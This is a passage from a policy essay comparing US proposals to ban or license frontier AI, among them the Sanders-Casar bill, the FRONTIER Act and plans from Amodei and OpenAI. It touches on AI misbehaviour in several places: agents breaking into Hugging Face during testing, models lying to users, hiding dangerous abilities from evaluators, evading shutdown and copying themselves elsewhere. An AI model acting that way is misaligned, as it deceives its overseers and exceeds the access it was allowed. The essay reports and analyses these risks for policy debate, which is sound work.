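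The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, who recklessly break certain provisions. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, or face a court action to dissolve it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

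One reason to threaten people with prison as well as companies with fines is that a fine may not deter a firm that expects superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars, whereas executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The word "recklessly" matters because a developer could build a forbidden system without intending to if dangerous abilities appear only after training. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew the training run might create superintelligence and went ahead, but not that the executive was trying to create it.

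The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker when it comes to identifying what the law forbids. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can detect and weigh, but a superintelligent model would be a file of numbers on a disk, much like a legal model.

The bill also departs from the extinction argument in two ways. First, the argument supports a ban until someone has a proven method of control. The Statement on Superintelligence demands such a ban, and MIRI's draft treaty is meant to provide one. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so developers who found a method of control would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Second, the bill would bind only the United States, though it would commit the government to seeking agreements abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese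 company caught up.

### Defining superintelligence in law

The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The summary of 3 September covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A press release from Sanders's office the same day set a higher threshold, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence". Three weeks later, the sponsors introduced the bill and described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions separately cover a system able to disempower humanity.

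The change from matching to exceeding matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scher and colleagues define as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The earlier wording would cover AGI, but the later wording might not. On the day the summary appeared, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra does qualify, the summary described a ban on a product that had gone on sale that day. Brockman had a commercial interest in suggesting that Astra was AGI, but under the bill OpenAI would have an equally strong interest in denying it.

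Neither the old wording nor the new specifies which humans a model has to beat. The table below gives a rough judgement of whether the best models of late 2026 would qualify, counting only work that a person could do at a computer.

| Compared with | "Match or exceed" across a broad range (3 September) | "Exceed" across most domains (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Yes | Probably |
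| A working specialist in each field | Arguably | Doubtful |
| The best person in each field | Doubtful | No |

Raising the threshold therefore does less to exempt existing models than one might expect. An average adult cannot draft a contract in Finnish, debug a database or explain the side effects of a heart drug, but a good chatbot can attempt all three. If "human cognitive performance" means what a typical person can do, a court could find that current models already exceed it in most domains.

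The word "most" is also a problem, because the result depends on how somebody lists the domains. Suppose a regulator tests a model on translation, tax law, programming and running a restaurant for a year, and it beats people at everything except the restaurant. That is three domains out of four, so the model is banned. If the regulator splits running a restaurant into hiring, budgeting, bargaining with suppliers and calming angry customers, and the model does badly at each, the same model beats people in only three domains out of seven and is legal.

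Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would narrow the definition of artificial superintelligence by requiring long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket's summary. A chatbot that answers a question and stops would probably fall outside that definition, however good the answer. The narrower definition fits the extinction argument better, since a system that acts only when asked is much less likely to take control of anything. But developers have been working hard to make models operate on their own for longer, so the definition would exclude fewer products each year.

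The disempowerment definition avoids the question of whom to compare a model with, and no existing model is known to meet it. But nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a model fits the definition. The department would have to infer the answer from narrower tests, such as how well a model hacks computers or evades a shutdown command, and experts would disagree about how much those tests prove.

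The ban on precursor characteristics partly solves this problem, because the department could act on a narrower ability without waiting for a finished superintelligence. But it is also the part of the bill most likely to cover existing models. Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to their users, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing false message on request. If "deceive humans" only means being able to deceive them, every leading model qualifies. If it means hiding plans from the people supervising the system, far fewer would qualify, and the department would need a reliable way to detect this.

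No legal definition of superintelligence removes the dilemma entirely. A definition narrow enough to exempt every current product may apply only after a developer has built the system the law was meant to prevent. A ban that takes effect earlier has to cover less capable systems, some of which will be useful and harmless.

### The compute threshold and ChatGPT

The threshold for the pause is much easier to apply, because a company can calculate how many operations it used. But the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by 2026 standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The models that the sponsors worry about are far more capable than GPT-4.

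The compute threshold is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are at or below half the bill's threshold, although the MIRI researchers counted them as near the frontier in 2025. Better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same compute. The pause would therefore bar a university from fine-tuning a model of GPT-4's size but let a company keep training successors to DeepSeek-R1.

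The secretary could deal with this by lowering the figure in the yearly adjustment as methods improved, but the rule would then cover more companies, many with no ambition to build superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty is stricter from the start. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²², so training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would be illegal. S. 2938 sets a higher threshold for advanced AI than either proposal, at 10²⁶ operations.

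Roll Call reports that Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide notes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The pause would stop companies from training and modifying models above the threshold and from releasing new ones, but people could keep using those already on the market, including ChatGPT.

ChatGPT could stay available during a pause, but OpenAI could not retrain the model behind it to correct a bias or resist a newly discovered jailbreak. The company could presumably still filter the model's inputs and outputs, though filtering is often a poor substitute for fixing the fault. A long pause could therefore leave millions of people using a product with known weaknesses. An exemption for security fixes could largely avoid this problem.

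The permanent ban threatens ChatGPT more, because published descriptions of the bill mention no exception for products already in use. If the department decided that the model behind ChatGPT could deceive humans in the sense the law forbids, it could order OpenAI to remove that ability. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and if OpenAI failed, the department's remaining option would be to have the model disabled.

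## The case for licensing AI like nuclear power, aircraft, medicines or food

Licensing doesn't require anyone to settle in advance which models count as superintelligence, because an authority judges each model separately. Governments already license reactors, airliners and medicines, all of which can kill people and are still in use. Casar has argued that someone selling tacos from a food truck faces more regulation than a company building a frontier model.

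These regimes differ a great deal, so we can compare them by applying each to the same imaginary frontier model, Heron. Its developer plans to start training it in January, use the finished model internally from June (partly to write code for its successor) and sell it from September. Heron will write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web.

### Reactors

In the United States, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe. Under the older procedure, the company needs a permit before construction and a licence before operation. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence before they build, but they must still pass a list of inspections and tests before loading fuel.

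The company has to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. Its engineers assume particular accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and calculate whether the emergency systems would keep the fuel from melting. They also estimate how often equipment will fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once every 20 × 100 × 100 = 200,000 years. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is no more than once every 10,000 years.

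The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

NRC inspectors work at every operating plant, and the agency can fine the owner or close the plant. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for about two years because operators had been sleeping on duty.

Under this regime, Heron's developer would need approval before January and again before June. That timing suits AI well because it would cover the testing stage, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the developer would struggle to supply the evidence needed for approval. Nuclear engineers know how uranium behaves before they build a reactor, whereas Heron's developer would have no failure rates to multiply into an overall risk estimate before training began. The copies of Heron also share every parameter,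 so a trick that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on all of them.

OpenAI has adopted a practice from nuclear regulation, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that the company now writes one before any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. British nuclear regulators have long required safety cases from operators and can reject them, but no American regulator has that power over OpenAI's.

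### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer can fly a prototype before proving that the design is safe, but not with paying passengers. To sell the aircraft, it must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets published standards. The wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Any failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as roughly once in a billion flight hours. The factory and each finished aircraft then need their own certificates.

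After a crash, a separate agency investigates, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved.

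Heron's developer could train the model freely and use the summer to get it certified. Testers would need a target, such as misbehaviour in fewer than one conversation in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about three million conversations without a failure, because a model that failed at a rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many. An AI company could easily run this test, but the result is valid only if the test conversations resemble real use. Unlike airline passengers, who don't look for ways to crash the plane, some of Heron's users will deliberately look for prompts that make it misbehave.

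Repairs would be easier than in aviation as long as Heron ran only on its developer's servers, because the company could fix every copy in an afternoon. If the company had published the model's parameters, nobody could take every copy out of use. An AI agent might also copy itself to another computer during testing, which an aircraft prototype can't do.

### Medicines

The comparison with medicines goes back to the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He wrote before ChatGPT existed, and self-driving cars were among his examples. Tutt thought that courts would struggle with algorithms that learn, because it is hard to predict their mistakes, explain them afterwards or decide who is responsible. His agency would sort algorithms by risk and set standards for testing them, and only the most dangerous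 would need its approval before going on the market.

A drug company must tell the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, a few hundred patients and finally up to several thousand, randomly assigning participants to the drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA approves the drug for sale only if the company shows that it works for a stated condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can later demand warnings or withdraw approval. Companies sometimes act first. In 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after five years on sale because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

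A trial would work quite well for a single use of Heron. Researchers could, for example, give it to half the pupils in a school district as a mathematics tutor and compare exam results. But Heron, unlike a drug, isn't intended for a stated condition. Evidence that it teaches algebra would reveal little about how it responds to a lonely teenager or whether it would help a poisoner. Doctors can also prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but they are trained to make that decision, whereas Heron's users could try anything they liked.

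A trial of 5,000 people would also be very unlikely to include the one user in a hundred million who wants to make a pathogen. A drug mostly endangers the patients who hope to benefit from it, but the victims of that user's attack would never have chosen to use Heron.

### Food

Most foods need no approval before sale, though new additives generally do. Manufacturers must identify and control hazards such as salmonella, and keep records. The FDA inspects factories and, since 2011, has been able to order a recall if a company refuses to organise one. In 2015 a judge sentenced the former chief executive of the Peanut Corporation of America to 28 years in prison after the company's contaminated products caused an outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that made more than 700 people ill and was linked to nine deaths.

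The food truck in Casar's example faces a stricter rule in one respect, because its owner usually needs a health permit before opening. The permit covers the kitchen and the person running it, and the owner doesn't need approval for each new dish. The charter for AI companies in the Sanders-Casar bill would work in much the same way, except that the new department would also have to approve each new AI product.

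Under the ordinary food rules, Heron would go on sale in September without anyone's permission. Its developer would need a written plan for controlling hazards and could face inspections and a recall. A recall would fail if the developer had published Heron's parameters, because people could keep copying them for free, whereas a bad batch of peanut butter eventually runs out. Inspectors also often learn about a contaminated product when people fall ill. A society can recover from an outbreak of food poisoning, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. These rules are therefore poorly suited to Heron's most dangerous abilities, though they would suit a shop's chatbot that answers questions about parcels.

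### The missing safety test

Reactor, aircraft and drug regulators rely on tests that experts broadly accept, but frontier AI has nothing comparable. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes AI risk management as in its infancy and warns that it could easily take decades to mature. It recommends that companies release rough safety rules early and keep improving them, as they do with software. That is a reasonable way to learn, but a licensing office would have to decide on each model with whatever tests existed at the time.

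The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of a policy proposal by OpenAI, found that most of what such a regime would need to work, including agreed thresholds and competent assessors, did not yet exist.

Supporters can reply that licensing has often begun before the science was ready. The United States started certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when engineers knew far less than they do now about metal fatigue or flying in cloud, and the tests improved as investigators studied crashes. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect test. But it offers less reassurance about an AI disaster that nobody could recover from, because aviation regulators learned from many accidents that each killed a limited number of people.

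### What these regimes cost and what they prevent

People who warn about the cost of licensing usually cite nuclear power. The developers of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

Licensing only partly explains why American reactors became more expensive to build. In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising labour caused over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulation accounted for only part of that increase. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that South Korea's construction costs fell over time, so safety rules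 don't inevitably make each new reactor more expensive than the last.

For AI, the delay would matter more than the cost. Vogtle's licence took almost four years, about the time between GPT-4's release and December 2026. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but a frontier model could be obsolete after that long.

Medicine approval is slow as well. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Critics point out that the number was already falling and that other countries saw declines too. But people do die when a good drug is delayed. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. They calculated that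 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, regulators should accept a chance of more than 20% of approving a drug that doesn't work, instead of the usual 2.5%.

Trials also prevent deaths that nobody would have foreseen. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, as intended, and doctors had reason to expect fewer heart attacks. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which a product looked promising in mid-stage trials and then failed a larger one, usually because it didn't work. Similarly, an AI model that scores well on a safety benchmark may have improved only on the benchmark.

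The record in aviation is even better. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight, in accidents or attacks, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a roughly 39-fold improvement. Much of this came from better engines, radar and pilot training, but regulation helped to spread improvements that airlines might otherwise have adopted slowly. For example, after an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, the FAA required large passenger jets to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

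### Amodei's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs and asked for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

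Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary published with the essay, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The proposal is weaker than its aviation comparison suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA approves the design, whereas Heron could apparently go on sale in September unless the government objected. The government also could not have stopped the earlier training or internal use. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and asks for faster approvals, so he clearly doesn't want AI models to face similar delays.

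By November, Amodei (2026) wanted the government to act earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could stop training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors do in banks, with access much like an employee's.

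Under the pacing principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and could halt any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no values for the thresholds.

Under the speed limit, the newest part of the proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next frontier model, and the agency could extend the wait. Amodei likens the limit to the control rod that slows a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

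If Heron finished training on 1 June, its developer could not use it to improve its successor until at least 31 July, or 30 August with a 90-day wait. Researchers would study Heron during that time. Safety work could continue, and the developer could presumably keep using an older model to write the successor's code.

A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable". Regulators would also have to decide what counts as helping, for example, whether Heron has helped if staff use its summary of a research paper to design the next training run. Still, the wait addresses a real weakness of the FAA comparison, because an AI model, unlike an airliner, could help design its successor while regulators are still inspecting it.

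### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want an industry-wide limit on how far AI can surpass people, which would rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing.

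They go beyond the usual worry about a model with bad goals, arguing that even a system perfectly aligned with human values could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this a "high-level idea" whose details will "matter a lot".

They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Suppose a model gives the three correct fragments of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is the cube root of 1/64, which is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a model that predicted every fragment with certainty would score 1. A capability limit would therefore forbid scores below some figure.

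The measure has serious gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had outlined the idea on 22 November, admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make Heron much better at hacking while keeping its perplexity within the limit.

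As it stands, this proposal gives no authority the power to block anything. Diario TI notes that it gives governments no specific role and leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Altman had earlier welcomed the idea of a federal framework, and OpenAI could support a law that turned the limits into licence conditions. Without such a law, each company would have to trust its competitors to respect the limits.

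### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would license the organisations that check AI companies, but not the models themselves. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.

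The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight or escapes control.

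Suppose a verifier discovers in July that Heron can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If it considers the risk imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend Heron's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. If the developer ignored the order, it could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days, and wilful violations would be crimes.

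The bill thus gives the government broad power but makes it prove its case, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to prove that its aircraft is safe. How readily a secretary could act depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, a court could read this as covering Heron even if an attack were years away. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the licensed-verifier model, reads the power more narrowly. It supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

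If a smaller company trained a model above the compute threshold, the secretary could suspend it, but no licensed verifier would be inside the company to notice that the model was dangerous.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would override only weaker state laws, while the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the kinds it covers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators are drafting a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

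The table compares what each proposal would let an authority stop.

| Proposal | Training | Internal use | Release | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | No | No | Yes | The government, using outside tests |
| Amodei, November | Yes | Yes, plus a 60-to-90-day wait before helping to build a successor | Yes | Mostly the government |
| Altman and Brockman | No authority named | No authority named | No authority named | The developer, to an unnamed judge |
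| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | The government |
| Sanders-Casar bill, after its pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer |

### Whether licensing protects the companies that ask for it

A regulator can end up serving the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves because it keeps competitors out. When Amodei published his June plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made such an accusation in November. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else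 out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

Most of these proposals would not apply to small companies. Anthropic's June rules would apply to a firm like Argil only if it trained an enormous model and had either hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. A start-up that hoped to overtake Anthropic would eventually meet those thresholds, but by then it could probably afford an audit. Drug approval is much harder on newcomers, since a small company's first product may need the same expensive trials as a new drug from Pfizer.

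Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Each complaint could be right about a different kind of law, because mild rules with a lot of paperwork favour incumbents, whereas a strict limit on capability would hurt the leading companies most.

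A rule can be good even if incumbents support it. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that America's large meatpackers wanted federal inspection in 1906 partly because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened smaller rivals. But customers also had good reason to want inspected meat.

The kind of capture seen at Boeing is harder to dismiss. AI companies control most of the information about frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them, so a regulator would have to rely on the companies' help. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the industry, and congressional auditors would check their independence every year. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. Victims could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, so the main thing keeping it honest would have to be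 the government's power to revoke its licence.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is also fair. A president could try to block Heron because it gave answers he disliked. Anthropic's framework would limit the blocking power to the four dangers, and the FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and allow court appeals. These safeguards would also slow an honest regulator, which is dangerous if Heron has already begun to break into other companies' computers.

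### Whether licensing is too weak

Many supporters of a ban think that licensing assumes a developer can make superintelligence safe, and that nobody has shown this. Amodei believes it can be done and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

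He supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would bind a company determined to get around them. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless failing them had consequences. A reluctant company could also write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed almost nothing. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

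Amodei's November proposal answers part of this criticism, because a regulator could halt training after a bad result, but the regulator would still have to recognise one. If Heron hid a dangerous ability during testing, the licence would give the public false confidence, and the developer could cite the licence to resist later government intervention.

The criticism applies much less to a licence that puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can show that a superintelligent system is controllable, an honest licensing office would refuse every application to build one, which would have much the same effect as a ban. Supporters of a ban doubt that the office would stay honest with trillions of dollars at stake and a foreign rival close behind. Their doubt has some basis, since the FAA let Boeing check much of its own work on an aircraft worth far less. But a legislature could repeal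 a ban under the same pressure.

In June Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than his aviation model provides. He didn't want to write those rules yet. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could reasonably reply that Congress should start on them now because it is slow.

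## The case against restraining generative AI

A licensing office and a ban would both, at first, prevent anyone outside Heron's developer from using it. Opponents of restraint think preventing use often does more harm than good. They have five main reasons, which aren't always consistent with each other. For example, one opponent of a bill may expect AI to cure most cancers within ten years, while another expects it to spread as slowly as electricity did.

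### Delay costs lives and income

If a medicine that would save 1,000 people a year arrives a year late, about 1,000 people die who could have lived. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI companies, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

There is some evidence that generative AI improves medical care. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an AI assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. But the patients' recovery was not measurably better, and OpenAI helped run the study.

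Also in 2025, the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with generative AI to treat a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose.

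Some of the best medical evidence for AI comes from systems that are not generative. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more breast cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. That system classifies X-rays, so even a complete ban on generative AI would still allow it.

At work, the results depend on the job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools probably save time, but the comparison was biased because some programmers avoided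 submitting tasks they might have had to do without AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers and found average time savings of about 3% and no significant effect on earnings.

In science, the number of papers is the easiest output to measure. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted between about a third and 60% more manuscripts, depending on the archive. More manuscripts don't necessarily mean more discoveries. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns that in fields as competitive as science and law, productivity gains can feed an arms race that adds little value to society. For example, if AI lets every laboratory write twice as many grant applications, the same number will still get funding.

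The forecasts are much larger. Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over a decade. But the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) expected it to raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% in ten years. These estimates differ too much for anyone to count the lives that would be lost to a delay.

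Advocates of restraint can reply that most proposals would sacrifice only some of these benefits. Penda's assistant is part of the clinics' record-keeping software, so even Amnesty's product ban would probably spare it. A pause on training would leave it running but delay improvements. A ban on superintelligence would not affect it, and would sacrifice only benefits that people have forecast but nobody has measured. Those benefits could still be enormous, and weighing them against a small chance of catastrophe is a separate problem.

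### Adults should be free to use and publish with these tools

People use chatbots to write novels, translate sermons and ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. Opponents of restraints argue that adults should not need official permission to do any of this, or to publish software that lets others do it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that restricting a model's release mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. They compare it with earlier attempts to control dangerous information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. Congress passed a narrower version that applied only to people who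 knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It includes among these the belief that AI may escape control. But a parent who thinks a frontier model could kill her children might reply that she can reasonably reject being exposed to that risk. The principle works better for risks that users take themselves.

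American courts have given this argument some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, so even a ban on a particular use of AI can fail in court.

It is less clear that the protection extends to a model or its output. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can read a model's parameters. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that a chatbot's words counted as speech. Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot, later settled with the family.

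Even if the First Amendment does apply, a restriction may survive. When a rule doesn't single out particular messages, courts usually ask whether it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test in January 2025, when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, though about 170 million Americans used it. A government could defend a compute threshold similarly, because the threshold applies regardless of what the model writes. An outright ban on ChatGPT would be harder to defend, both under this test and under human rights law.

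The free-speech argument also has little to offer an AI agent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they weren't expressing anyone's opinion.

### AI is an ordinary technology whose effects arrive slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They expect the change to be slow because somebody has to turn a better model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which is the slowest step.

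Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came only after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, roughly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Safety concerns also delay the adoption of new technology. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

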